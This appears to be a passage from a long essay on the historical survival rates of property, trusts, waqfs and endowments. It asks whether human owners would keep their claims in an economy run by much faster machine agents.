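Barone and Mocetti were surprised that any trace of an advantage remained after six centuries, since studies of parents and children suggest that it should vanish within a few generations. But the same numbers are discouraging for anyone hoping to live on inherited property. At an elasticity of 0.025, a 12 per cent difference today implies that the richer families started with roughly ninety times the wealth of the poorer ones, so almost all of their lead has gone. If we read the elasticity as the share of the original log gap that survived for 584 years, that gap shrank by about 0.6 per cent a year.

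That rate describes position rather than property. A family might have lost its palace in 1530 and made a new fortune in 1850. Barone and Mocetti also found that people are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths today if others with their surname did the same work in 1427. Families therefore passed down some of their advantage through careers, which would not help humans in an economy where machines do the work. Property alone would probably have preserved less of that advantage.

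The surname method has weaknesses. Some present-day Florentines descend from migrants who happened to have an old Florentine surname, which would make the real link look weaker than it is. More than half of the surnames of 1427 have no match in the modern data, either because the families died out or left, or because privacy rules hide any surname with five or fewer taxpayers. Barone and Mocetti ran tests that suggest these gaps do not explain the result, but they accept that they cannot rule out some bias.

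The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that families keep their position for much longer than most economists believe. Some of his estimates, summarised by Barone and Mocetti, reach back to 1300 in England and 1700 in Sweden. In a study of rare English surnames, he and Neil Cummins found a significant correlation between the wealth of families five generations apart. One reason to study whole surnames is that an individual's wealth depends partly on luck, which tends to average out across a large group. Clark argues more broadly that status is highly persistent and that its persistence has stayed fairly constant across the centuries.

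Clark's critics think his averages are misleading. Raj Chetty and colleagues argue that distinctive surnames often identify an ethnic or racial group, so Clark may be measuring how slowly such groups converge rather than how slowly individual families rise and fall. Other researchers tested some of his predictions and found no support for them. Barone and Mocetti add that the English wealth figures come from estates at death, so they omit whatever parents gave away while alive. Even if Clark is right that the grandchildren of the rich tend to be rich, each generation may have lost much of what it inherited and earned it back.

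### Why losses come together

If losses were independent, an owner could protect against them by holding several kinds of asset. A claim with a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year has a 39 per cent chance of failing within a century. The chance of losing ten such claims in that time is about one in 11,000 if they fail independently, but still 39 per cent if the same event would destroy them all.

The historical record is much closer to the second case. Two of the three total losses in the share data came between 1914 and 1949, when the rate of total loss was about 0.25 per cent a year. Since 1950 the rate has been about 0.06 per cent. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* reports that almost every stock market had closed by 1 August 1914. For foreign government debt, Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that the deepest losses followed wars, revolutions and the break-up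 of empires.

Such events hit different kinds of property at once. A Russian who owned a factory, an estate and government bonds in 1917 held three assets that all depended on one state. In Germany, shares and bonds both lost about nine tenths of their real value in the Second World War and its aftermath, and a mixture of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds would have lost about 89 per cent. Dimson and colleagues write that such a mixture has never fallen by more than half in real terms, even though shares and bonds have each lost over 70 per cent several times, but the German case shows that this cannot be true of every country taken separately.

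Spain was neutral in both world wars, but its civil war closed the Madrid exchange from 1936 to 1940 and destroyed much of the real value of Spanish shares.

Owners also had little warning. Dimson and colleagues compared an index of geopolitical threats with world share returns over the following month and year, and found no relationship. Falling share prices gave only slightly more warning. In the study by Jorion and Goetzmann, markets that closed for good had fallen by 27 per cent in the year before, while those that later recovered had fallen by 16 per cent. An investor who sold after every fall of that size would have left many markets that later did well.

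Holding property in several countries works better than holding it in one. The world index that Jorion and Goetzmann built still grew by 4.74 per cent a year after they allowed for the failed markets. But governments often find it easier to refuse claims by foreigners. British and French holders of Russia's imperial bonds received a little compensation in the 1980s and 1990s, but they still lost more than 99 per cent of the present value. Spreading the risk also requires several legal systems that do not fail together. If most of a fast economy sat in a few dense cities under similar laws, as Hanson's em economy might, a human owner would have few separate places to hold property.

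### A range of yearly loss rates

The figures worked out above measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into a single number.

| Claim | What counts as loss | Record | Loss rate per year | Left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a national market | Total loss | 3 in about 2,770 market-years | 0.1% | 90% |
| The same, with ten missing failures added | Total loss | 13 in about 3,270 market-years | 0.4% | 67% |
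| Family position in Florence | Shrinking of the original wealth gap | 2–3% of the gap left after 584 years | 0.6% | 55% |
| Foreign government debt | Default, with an average loss of 45% | 205 in at most 18,200 country-years | 1.1% or more | 33% or less |

A defensible estimate of the rate at which private claims are lost is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year. The low end suits an owner who holds a whole national market, counts only total losses, and has someone competent managing the investment. The high end suits an owner who also counts losses of about half the value, or whose country is less stable than the ones with good records. At 0.1 per cent a year, 37 per cent of claims last a millennium, and at 1 per cent, about one in 22,000 does. If losses follow the fast agents' time, a slow owner at k = 1,000 would need a rate about seventy times lower than even 0.1 per cent to have an even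 chance of keeping a claim for fifty human years.

The range covers whole markets and governments, so it leaves out the ordinary ways individuals lose property, such as fraud, a bankrupt company or a forgotten account. A single holding that nobody watches would probably disappear much sooner. The data also come mostly from countries rich or powerful enough to have stock exchanges, and they include almost nothing about people like the Tasmanians, whose claims no court ever recorded. The table omits land because the cases above do not come from a systematic count. A few wars and revolutions account for most of the losses, so the 2,770 market-years contain far less independent evidence than 2,770 separate observations would.

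The formula also wrongly treats every claim as equally risky. Suppose half of all claims have an annual loss rate of 0.1 per cent and the other half 2 per cent, for an average of 1.05 per cent. Applying the average to all of them predicts that 0.003 per cent will survive a millennium, but 18 per cent would, nearly all of them from the safer half. Over very long periods, the safest kinds of claim therefore matter much more than the average. Trusts and foundations are obvious candidates for the safest kinds because their founders design them to last.

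## How long trusts, foundations and endowments have lasted

A *trust* splits the ownership of property between a trustee and a *beneficiary*. The founder hands the property to the trustee, who holds legal title and may lease, sell or reinvest it. The trustee must use the proceeds for the beneficiary, and a court will enforce that duty. The beneficiary can be a baby, a traveller or a grandchild not yet born. A charitable trust has a purpose, such as feeding the poor of a town, instead of a beneficiary, and a public official can sue to enforce it. Colleges and many foundations achieve much the same result by being corporations. The corporation owns the property itself, and its managers have a duty to pursue the purposes in its charter. An *endowment* is property that such an institution keeps to fund its work from the income.

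People set up trusts, foundations and endowments to manage property when they will not be around to do it themselves, so the record of these arrangements is the closest historical parallel to slow ownership. Slow owners are somewhat better placed than dead founders because they can still read the accounts and dismiss a trustee, though late. If a trustee at k = 1,000 sends a question at nine in the evening and gets the answer at nine the next morning, it has waited sixteen months in its own time. A founder's absence does seem to raise costs. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Brian Galle compared donors' records with the tax returns of American private foundations and found that overhead relative to grants rises by about 12 per cent as soon as the last living donor dies.

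A trust can survive in three senses. The institution may still exist, its money may still buy as much as it once did, and it may still serve the purpose or people its founder chose. Many old trusts have survived in only one or two of these senses.

### A bond from 1648

One of the world's oldest financial claims still being paid is a loan rather than a trust, but it shows how much the three kinds of survival can differ. In 1648 a Dutch water board, the Lekdijk Bovendams, borrowed 1,000 guilders to build a pier in the river Lek and promised to pay interest for ever. Yale's rare book library acquired the bond in 2003 as an artefact. In 2015 a curator, Timothy Young, took it to the Netherlands and collected €136.20 in back interest, as Yale Alumni Magazine's *Long-term investment* reports.

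The board dates from 1323, and its successor still maintains the dikes and pays interest on the bond, but the bond has lost most of its value. In 1648, 1,000 guilders was several years' wages for a craftsman, and the bond now earns €11.35 a year, according to Young's account in Design Observer. The alumni magazine gives the interest rate as 5 per cent, but 1,000 guilders convert to about €454, on which €11.35 is only 2.5 per cent. The board or a successor must have halved the rate at some point, and inflation caused the rest of the loss.

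The bond probably lasted because the Dutch always needed the dikes and because paying the interest soon cost so little that nobody had a reason to refuse. The holder must collect the interest at least once a generation, according to 24oranges' *Dutch centuries-old bond keeps paying interest*. Yale met this condition easily with one visit in twelve years. If the paymasters lived at k = 1,000 and counted generations by their own lives, the holder would have to collect about every nine days.

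*A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*, a Yale News article, reports that the water authority knows of only five such bonds. Collectors and librarians hear about these five, but there is no trace of the holders who lost their bonds or whose heirs forgot what the paper was.

### Monasteries, chantries and colleges

English monasteries were meant to last forever, and many had lasted several centuries when Henry VIII closed all of them, more than 800, in four years. His officials valued their property in 1535. Parliament dissolved the smaller houses in 1536, and the larger ones surrendered under pressure by 1540. The crown gave most of the monks pensions and sold much of the land to nobles and gentry to pay for wars.

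Those sales made the seizure permanent. When Henry's daughter Mary restored the Catholic faith in the 1550s, the families who had bought monastic land sat in Parliament. They accepted the Pope's authority again only after his envoy agreed that they could keep the land. When a slow owner loses property in one fast generation, innocent and influential buyers may hold the property by the time the owner notices.

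A *chantry* was an endowment that paid a priest to say masses for the founder's soul. Parliament abolished more than two thousand of them in 1547 because it considered such masses superstition. When the founders set up these endowments, their contemporaries approved of the purpose and lawyers would have considered it safe. Within a few generations the purpose had become an offence, so careful drafting could not have saved the money.

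The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge owned the same sort of land and also prayed for their founders, and they nearly met the same end. An act of 1545 gave Henry the power to take them. He had the Cambridge colleges surveyed, but changed his mind after their friends at court, including his queen, Catherine Parr, argued for them. He founded Trinity College instead, partly with property from dissolved monasteries. The act of 1547 expressly spared the colleges. They trained the clergy and officials that the crown needed, and their former students were close enough to the king to speak to him in time.

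Inflation was the next danger, because colleges let their farms on long leases at fixed money rents. In 1576 Parliament required the colleges to take a third of each rent in grain, or in money at the current price of grain. Two centuries later Adam Smith reported in *The Wealth of Nations* that this third brought in nearly twice as much as the other two thirds. The fixed part had therefore lost about three quarters of its value against grain. Without the act, the colleges might have become poor even while keeping their land and most of their legal rights.

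The colleges kept their founders' purposes less well. All Souls College, Oxford, was founded in 1438, and its fellows were to pray for Henry V and the English who died in the wars in France. It is now a research institute. Victorian parliaments rewrote most colleges' statutes and in 1871 opened nearly all their posts to people outside the Church of England. The essayist gwern, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, attributes the survival of so many old rules at Oxford and Cambridge to England's unusual continuity of institutions and property rights. That cannot be the whole explanation, because England confiscated all the monasteries' property under Henry VIII.

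### Waqfs

Merton College, Oxford, received its statutes in 1264. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) reports one legal scholar's view that, translated into Arabic, the statutes would pass for the deed of a *waqf*, an Islamic trust in which a founder permanently gives up land or buildings to pay for a stated service. Waqfs paid for mosques, hospitals, fountains, soup kitchens and at least one lighthouse, and some supported donkeys and storks. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs, with a combined income equal to a third of the state's.

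Piety was one motive for founding waqfs, and fear of the ruler was another. Sultans short of money confiscated private fortunes, but they hesitated to touch property considered sacred under the law. Wealthy people who founded no waqf gave the sultan a widely accepted excuse to take everything. A founder could appoint himself manager, draw a salary of 10 to 15 per cent of the income, hire his relatives and choose his successor. In return, he had to do something for other people. Of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, only 7 per cent served the founder's family alone, while 75 per cent served both the family and outsiders.

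Waqfs were protected from confiscation, though imperfectly. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate large waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had more success in the 1470s, when he turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property to pay for his army. The anger this caused influenced the struggle over his succession, and his son Bayezid II gave the villages back.

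Kuran explains this restraint partly by incentives. In eighteenth-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded between 80 and 90 per cent of all waqfs. The officials who would have carried out a general seizure were sheltering their own families' wealth in waqfs, and any of them might soon fall from favour. They therefore had a strong interest in protecting all waqfs, even though the system cost the treasury a great deal. Slow owners would be much safer if the fast agents around them kept their own savings in the same legal form.

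Rigidity finally undid the waqfs. A manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, a principle that Kuran calls static perpetuity. He imagines a waqf that supports an inn for caravans. Two centuries later the trade route moves. The manager may not spend the money on a port, or even on another inn, so the income is wasted until a judge declares the purpose defunct and diverts the income to the poor. Managers and judges found ways around such rules, but these were often of doubtful legality, and each one made the system look less sacred. Some instructions were followed long after they had stopped making sense. Half a century after Turkey abolished its monarchy, congregations at certain Anatolian mosques still ended their services with a prayer for the health of the reigning sultan, because the deed required it.

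In the nineteenth century, city residents wanted sewers, street lighting and water piped to every house, and waqfs could not reorganise themselves to provide these services. European governments also disliked waqfs because they kept so much good land off the market. Reformers set up municipalities with the power to take over waqf property, usually for compensation, and states nationalised much of the rest. Greece had already taken its waqf land, about a third of the country, soon after breaking away from the Ottoman Empire in 1829.

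According to Kuran, the waqf suited the slow-changing economy of the Middle Ages but failed in the faster-changing one that followed. If he is right, the yearly chance of loss depends on how quickly the world around the institution changes, and a legal form that lasted a thousand years in a slow economy might last only a fraction of that time in a fast one.

### Funds built to grow

A few founders have tried to make money grow for centuries before anyone spends it. Benjamin Franklin got the idea from a 1784 parody by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which a Franklin-like figure leaves money to gather interest for hundreds of years. Franklin thanked Mathon de la Cour for the suggestion and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, according to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020).

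The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent to young tradesmen setting up in business. At that rate £1,000 becomes about £131,000 in a century. The cities would then spend most of it on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. Franklin forecast that the two funds together would reach about $36 million by the end of the second century. They actually held $6.5 million in 1991 (Yenawine 1995, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*).

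A return less than one percentage point a year below Franklin's 5 per cent is enough to produce a shortfall this large over two hundred years. Small differences in management also explain the gap between the two cities' funds. Boston's fund was about three times the size of Philadelphia's by 1890, and five times the size fifty years later. *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) quotes a Boston banker who credited "keeping the politicians out". Courts also stepped in to stop abuses.

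As apprenticeship died out, the trustees gradually relaxed the rules about who could borrow. Between 1960 and 1990 more than 7,000 medical students in Boston received loans, according to Mental Floss' *200 Year Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. Money from the halfway point had by then built a technical school in Boston and helped to create a science museum in Philadelphia, the Franklin Institute, which received another $850,000 at the end. Franklin would probably have been pleased with most of this. But his request to help young people and two cities was fairly general, which made it easier to follow than an instruction to pay a particular person.

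Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left his sons comparatively little and put most of his fortune in trust for descendants not yet born. The trust was to last until every son and grandson alive at his death, and any of their children then living, had died. Everything in it would then go to his eldest male descendants. The encyclopaedia article *Thellusson v Woodford* puts the fortune at more than £600,000, besides land, and says people expected it to grow to more than £14 million. The family challenged the will and lost. The last of the relatives whose deaths would end the trust died in 1856. The descendants then went back to court over which of them were the heirs, and the House of Lords decided the case in 1859. After sixty years of legal and other expenses, the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

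The lawyers and managers who kept the Thellusson trust going consumed its growth, even though nobody robbed the trust and the courts upheld it at every stage. Wellington Burt's estate in Michigan fared similarly in the twentieth century. Gwern estimates that it shrank from around $400 million in today's money to about $100 million over almost a century, even though the American economy grew and the trustees paid out little.

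Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, believed that governments could fund themselves from the income of huge endowments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, to last from 500 to 1,000 years. The first was to pay the Unitarian church one five-hundredth of its income after one year, two five-hundredths after two, and so on, and to accumulate the rest until 2444. By one estimate, the five trusts eventually held more than $12 million.

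After Holdeen's death in 1967, the church asked for all of the income at once. Its lawyers argued that the trusts would end up holding all the money in the world, and that Holdeen's descendants, who ran them, would have unimaginable power, as Mises Wire tells the story. On paper the fear has some basis. At 5 per cent a year, $12 million would grow by 2444 to about $85 quadrillion if nobody spent any of it. (The world economy would have grown too, and the church's share of the income would have risen every year.)

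The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) refused to let a dead man's estate accumulate for 400 years before going to a home run by the Freemasons. The test was whether the accumulation was reasonable in view of its purpose and circumstances. The same court's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) applied this test, so the judges did not need to predict whether the world economy would collapse. It held that Holdeen's accumulation had been void from the day he signed the deeds, and it gave the income to the church, as the deeds directed if the main plan proved unlawful.

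By the time of the judgment, nobody was defending the whole of Holdeen's scheme, whose eventual beneficiaries had not been born. The people who would gain from ending it had lawyers. Holdeen's son and daughter, the trustees, conceded that the trusts should not accumulate for their full terms. They still tried to save part of the plan, but the court ruled that they had no right to appeal, because wanting to keep a trust going does not give a trustee enough of an interest in the case. The state of Pennsylvania, which stood to inherit everything in 2444, fought only over the money already saved.

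### How the living limit the dead

Legal systems have long tried to stop owners from controlling property forever. These rules are relevant to slow owners because all of them are based on assumptions about how long people live.

Laws of *mortmain*, from the French for "dead hand", restricted gifts of land to the church and other bodies that never die. A medieval lord collected a payment when a tenant died, and managed the land if the heir was a child. He lost both when the land passed to an abbey. In 1279 Edward I forbade such transfers, and his successors then sold licences to make them. An act of 1736 voided most gifts of land to charity by will, largely because Parliament worried that clergymen were pressing the dying to disinherit their families. From 1891 Parliament allowed such gifts again as long as the charity sold the land, and in 1960 it repealed what was left of the mortmain laws.

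The traditional *rule against perpetuities* applies to private trusts. It makes a gift valid only if it is certain from the outset that anyone who ever becomes fully entitled to the property will do so within 21 years of the death of some person alive when the gift took effect. Lawyers call that person a *life in being*. A grandfather can therefore tie up an estate for his children's lifetimes and until their children come of age, but not much longer. Charlemagne Tower of Philadelphia, who died in 1889, came close to the limit with a trust that was to run until 21 years after the death of the last survivor among ten named descendants (*In re Estate of Tower*). Charities are largely exempt from the time limit, which is why Holdeen framed his plan as a charity and why the judges had to rely on whether it was reasonable.

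*Cy-près*, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", lets a court transfer a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or, in modern versions, wasteful. Under this rule, Kuran's imaginary inn could have become a hostel at the port. Cy-près keeps the institution and its money useful by giving up some of what the founder asked for, and waqfs suffered because they lacked a fully legitimate version of it. But the court must decide what counts as similar, and a human whose trust pays for food and medicine could lose that support if a fast judge thought a museum about humans was near enough.

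The rule against perpetuities breaks down once some people live a thousand times faster than others. Suppose a woman leaves her savings in trust for her grandchildren and names as the life in being an em friend who runs at k = 1,000. The em finishes a career of a hundred subjective years and shuts down permanently five weeks after the woman's death. The rule's 21 years then start to run, and a court has to decide whether to count them in human or em time. If it fills the period with human years, the grandchildren have time to grow up, but em trustees running at the same speed as the friend must follow the woman's instructions for 21,000 subjective years, several times the length of recorded history. If it uses the trustees' subjective years, the period ends in less than eight days, and the grandchildren lose the trust about six weeks after her death.

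Now suppose that instead of shutting down, the em retires to a very slow speed, as Hanson expects many to do, or leaves a backup in storage. The life in being may never end, so the rule no longer limits anything. Copies add a further problem. An em copied the day after the woman's death remembers being alive on the day she died, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether it was a life in being.

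Legislators could avoid the puzzles about death by choosing a fixed number of years. England did this in 2009, setting a limit of 125 years for new trusts. South Dakota and some other American states have dropped the rule. A fixed limit and the test of reasonableness both leave open whether to count calendar or subjective years. The Pennsylvania judges thought 400 years far too long for money to sit unspent, and at k = 1,000 that many subjective years pass in under five months. An ordinary trust that saves for a newborn until the age of eighteen would look like 18,000 years of hoarding to fast judges who counted in their own time.

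### Estimates of the yearly risk

Philip Trammell, an economist who has argued that many donors should invest their money now and give it away much later, took what he called a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions from roughly the past thousand years. For those that set out to last and had fairly well-defined values, he estimated the combined chance of seizure and *value drift*, meaning that later managers stop pursuing the founder's aims, at a "very tentative" 0.5 per cent a year. Michael Dickens (2020) quotes this estimate in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* and finds few others like it.

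The loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year for trusts and foundations is in the middle of the range of 0.1 to 1 per cent for private property generally, although they had seemed likely to be the safest kind of claim. The rate is this high partly because Trammell counts drift, which has no equivalent in a share index. If losses follow the fast agents' time, half of the funds would fail within about 51 human days at k = 1,000.

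Dickens tried to separate the risk of expropriation from the risk of drift. He estimates the rate of nationwide expropriation at about 0.05 per cent a year, based on the Russian and Chinese revolutions and weighting countries by the size of their markets. He doubles this to allow for governments that target particular owners, and thinks the resulting 0.1 per cent is probably too high. Drift would then account for most of Trammell's figure. I doubt that this split is reliable for endowments, because the monasteries and waqfs lost their property to selective seizures, which share prices do not record.

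 Dickens himself accepts that such cases are hard to estimate.

Dickens finds some support for 0.5 per cent in a calculation by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who put the yearly chance that a nation ceases to exist at the same figure. But a reader of Dickens's essay pointed out that many countries and churches have lasted for centuries by changing what they stood for. The Catholic Church, for example, promotes quite different things today than it did in the eleventh century. Counting surviving institutions therefore overstates how often their purposes survived.

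The sharpest dispute is over the waqfs. Thousands of founders meant their waqfs to be permanent, but very few remain, which gwern takes as strong evidence that long-term funds do not work. Trammell replies that the failures were not independent. If a single conquest or wave of confiscation can destroy every waqf in a region, and the chance of such an event is 0.5 per cent a year, then any given waqf has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. The chance that all 20,000 Ottoman waqfs would be gone by then is more than 99 per cent, and an observer who treated them as 20,000 separate trials would conclude that the yearly risk was far higher than it is. In gwern's view, this changes only the margin of error, because the waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments and still failed.

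Kuran's history partly supports each of them. A handful of political decisions ended a large share of the waqfs, as Trammell's argument requires, but many had already decayed one at a time as buildings fell idle and managers embezzled. The waqf record is therefore compatible with 0.5 per cent and with much higher figures. Trammell's own survey has the usual problem that institutions that vanished early are the hardest to find.

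Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, looked at a much shorter period of ten years. Its model compares giving now with investing for ten years and then giving. It multiplies three factors: the financial return, the change in how much good a dollar can do, and *persistence*, the extent to which the money is still there and still goes to high-impact causes. The estimates rest mostly on historical data and surveys of experts. Founders Pledge found that persistence mattered least of the three, and that good design could remove most of the risk. A fund can bind itself legally to spend only on charity, and it can be a separate legal body so that it does not fail if its parent does. The finding is not surprising, because at Trammell's rate a fund has a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At k = 1,000, the same rate would give it practically no chance of lasting ten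 human years. The charity has since launched such a fund, which held about $2 million when the charity published *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*.

All these figures are for charities, but a retired human would more likely depend on a family trust. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell said that the outright failures have generally been family trusts, and that foundations and religious bodies have done better. He stressed that there are few cases. A charity can find new beneficiaries when its original ones are gone, and most of those that have survived for centuries have done so. If a family trust replaced its human beneficiary, the trust would continue but that human would no longer benefit from it.

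## Whether loss of property follows human years, machine years or economic growth

The estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of property claims are lost each year comes from societies in which everybody thought at about the same speed. A calendar year was also a year in the life of every judge, tax collector and general, and in industrial countries it brought fairly steady economic growth. Historians therefore never had to ask whether losses depended on calendar time, the time officials experienced, or growth. In an economy run by fast agents, these three would no longer advance together, and the forecast for a slow owner changes enormously depending on which one the losses follow.

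### Three clocks

On the *calendar clock*, the chance of losing a claim depends on how many human years pass, however fast anyone thinks. On the *subjective clock*, it depends on how many years the fast agents experience. On the *growth clock*, it depends on how many times the economy doubles. Premise 2, that law, politics and finance change at the pace of the fast agents, amounts to choosing the subjective clock.

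Trammell estimates a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year for trusts and foundations. At that rate, 99.5 per cent of claims survive one human year if loss follows the calendar clock. If loss follows the subjective clock at k = 1,000, the same year contains 1,000 years of risk, and the share of claims that survive is exp(−0.005 × 1,000), or 0.7 per cent.

If loss of property follows economic growth, the yearly loss rate has to be converted into a loss per doubling of the economy. At recent growth rates the world economy doubles about every 20 years, a little slower than the 15 years Hanson gives for the past century. A loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year is therefore about 10 per cent per doubling. If the economy doubles every month, one human year contains twelve doublings, equal to 240 years of growth at today's pace, and 30 per cent of claims survive that year.

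In each case the survival rate after one human year is exp(−h × m), where m is the number of years of ordinary change in that year. On the calendar clock m is 1, on the subjective clock it is k, and on the growth clock it is today's doubling time divided by the new doubling time.

| Historical loss rate (h) | Calendar clock (m = 1) | k = 10 | Economy doubles yearly (m = 20) | k = 100 | Economy doubles monthly (m = 240) | k = 1,000 |
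|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 79% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 9% | 0.005% |

If the economy doubles every month, owners lose property as fast as they would at a speed ratio of 240. In Hanson's scenario, the rates of loss based on machine years and economic growth therefore differ by a factor of about four. The rate based on human years is much lower than both.

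Bryan Caplan made a conversion of this kind in his exchange with Hanson at Econlib. He supposed that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance per human year is around 40 per cent. That requires about a hundred em generations in a human year. With k = 1,000 and 25 subjective years to a generation, there are only 40, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. Caplan's starting rate was also low, since 0.5 per cent per generation is 25 times lower than 0.5 per cent per year. But he was asking about all humans losing their property at once, which should be rarer than the loss of one trust.

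Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what follows the year or two of the em era. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) quotes a passage from his book in which he warns that human assets may be protected only as long as em civilisation stays stable, which is hard to promise over tens of thousands of subjective years. So Hanson and Caplan both measured time in subjective years, without arguing for that choice.

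*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats the same problem more carefully in the context of human extinction. It separates two ways in which technology could destroy civilisation. With a *state risk*, each level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe per year. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all the levels, so faster growth lowers it. With a *transition risk*, the danger comes from the arrival of each new technology. Faster growth makes these arrivals more frequent but doesn't change their number, so the total risk stays the same.

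State risks to property build up with calendar time, and transition risks build up with economic growth. A slow owner is worse placed than a civilisation, because a civilisation has to get through the whole sequence of technologies at some point, while an owner has to get through perhaps fifty human years, and faster growth fits more risky transitions into those years.

A reader commenting on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* proposed telling such risks apart by imagining that growth halts for a thousand years. Owners would lose nothing on the growth clock, but at 0.5 per cent a year on the calendar clock they would lose more than 99 per cent of their claims. Growth also has to stop eventually, since an economy that doubled yearly for fifty years would be a million billion times larger. If the em era lasts ten doublings, as Hanson's earlier eras roughly did, owners would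 keep 37 per cent of their claims on the growth clock, whether the doublings take ten months or ten years.

### What makes people lose property

Most total losses of property in the historical record came from wars and revolutions. Fast agents could decide to go to war in minutes, but somebody would still have to build and move the weapons. At k = 1,000, a half-hour missile flight lasts three subjective weeks. How soon one side can out-arm another depends on how quickly factories multiply, so the frequency of wars might follow the growth clock more closely than the subjective one. Finnveden and colleagues take social processes and technological progress to be the main causes of wars and shifts of power, and argue that faster thought would speed up both. If wars and shifts of power sped up as much as thought did, humans would see a great deal of turmoil in a single year.

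Generational turnover is the cause of property loss most likely to follow machine years. Many chantry founders had been dead for generations when a new Protestant government abolished their endowments. Ems with careers of a subjective century would hand over to successors about every five weeks of calendar time. But in the MIT IDE interview, Hanson says that most ems would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. If a registry copies its clerks from the same original each morning, they all start with the same memory of what the registry promised. The subjective years of copies that pass nothing on should therefore not count towards turnover.

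New technology reduces the value of old assets, as railways reduced the value of canals. The pace of invention depends partly on thought and partly on experiments, equipment and construction, so it should fall somewhere between the pace of machine thought and the pace of economic growth.

Shifts of political power could follow human years, machine years or economic growth. A four-year term lasts four human years if human voters choose the rulers, but at k = 1,000 it lasts only about a day and a half of human time if fast agents choose their own rulers and measure the term in machine years.

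### The case for a fast clock

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, set out the historical pattern behind his forecast of monthly doubling. He took 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The early ones are really estimates of population, which is a fair substitute when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. He then looked for a small number of *growth modes*, each growing at its own constant rate, that together reproduce the series. In the version he prefers, an old mode of size x and a new one of size y combine as

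output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two modes add up. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and if a is close to zero, the change is long and gradual. The best fit has three modes, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming displaced hunting sharply (a = 2.4), while industry has blended slowly with farming (a = 0.094). In the model, the midpoint of this second change falls in 2020, which is why the real economy has not yet reached a doubling time of six years.

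Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each change of mode, including the earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The simpler model, with a = 1 throughout, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years. The jumps between its modes are much less regular, and they imply a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. On the growth clock, with h at 0.5 per cent, between 14 and 98 per cent of claims would survive one human year, so a close fit to the past does little to narrow the forecast. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a doubling time of a few months or less. At three months, 67 per cent of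 claims would survive the year.

In a short assessment of the book at Econlib, Caplan wrote that the world economy will never even double annually, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. When he raised bottlenecks in his original review, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming such bottlenecks at an accelerating rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* supports Hanson on whether a radical acceleration is possible, but notes that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. If Caplan is right, property loss that follows economic growth would be slower, but property loss that follows machines' subjective years would not, because fast agents could rewrite the law even without rapid growth.

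*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and its argument does not depend on growth modes. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, once AI systems together match human researchers, AI research effort would keep growing at least fivefold a year, even if developers could no longer scale up training. Over ten years, that would multiply total research effort about ten million times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Shortages of equipment and slow experiments would reduce this further, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

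If losses follow technology, a century of progress in a decade means m = 10. At a historical loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year, 95 per cent of claims survive each human year and 61 per cent survive the decade. With 300 years of progress, 22 per cent survive the decade. These losses are large, but much smaller than the near-total loss within a year that the subjective clock gives at k = 1,000. The calculation also suggests that technology changes far more slowly than the amount of thinking grows. However, most of the extra thinking in the calculation comes from running more researchers, and faster serial thought might suffer less from duplicated work.

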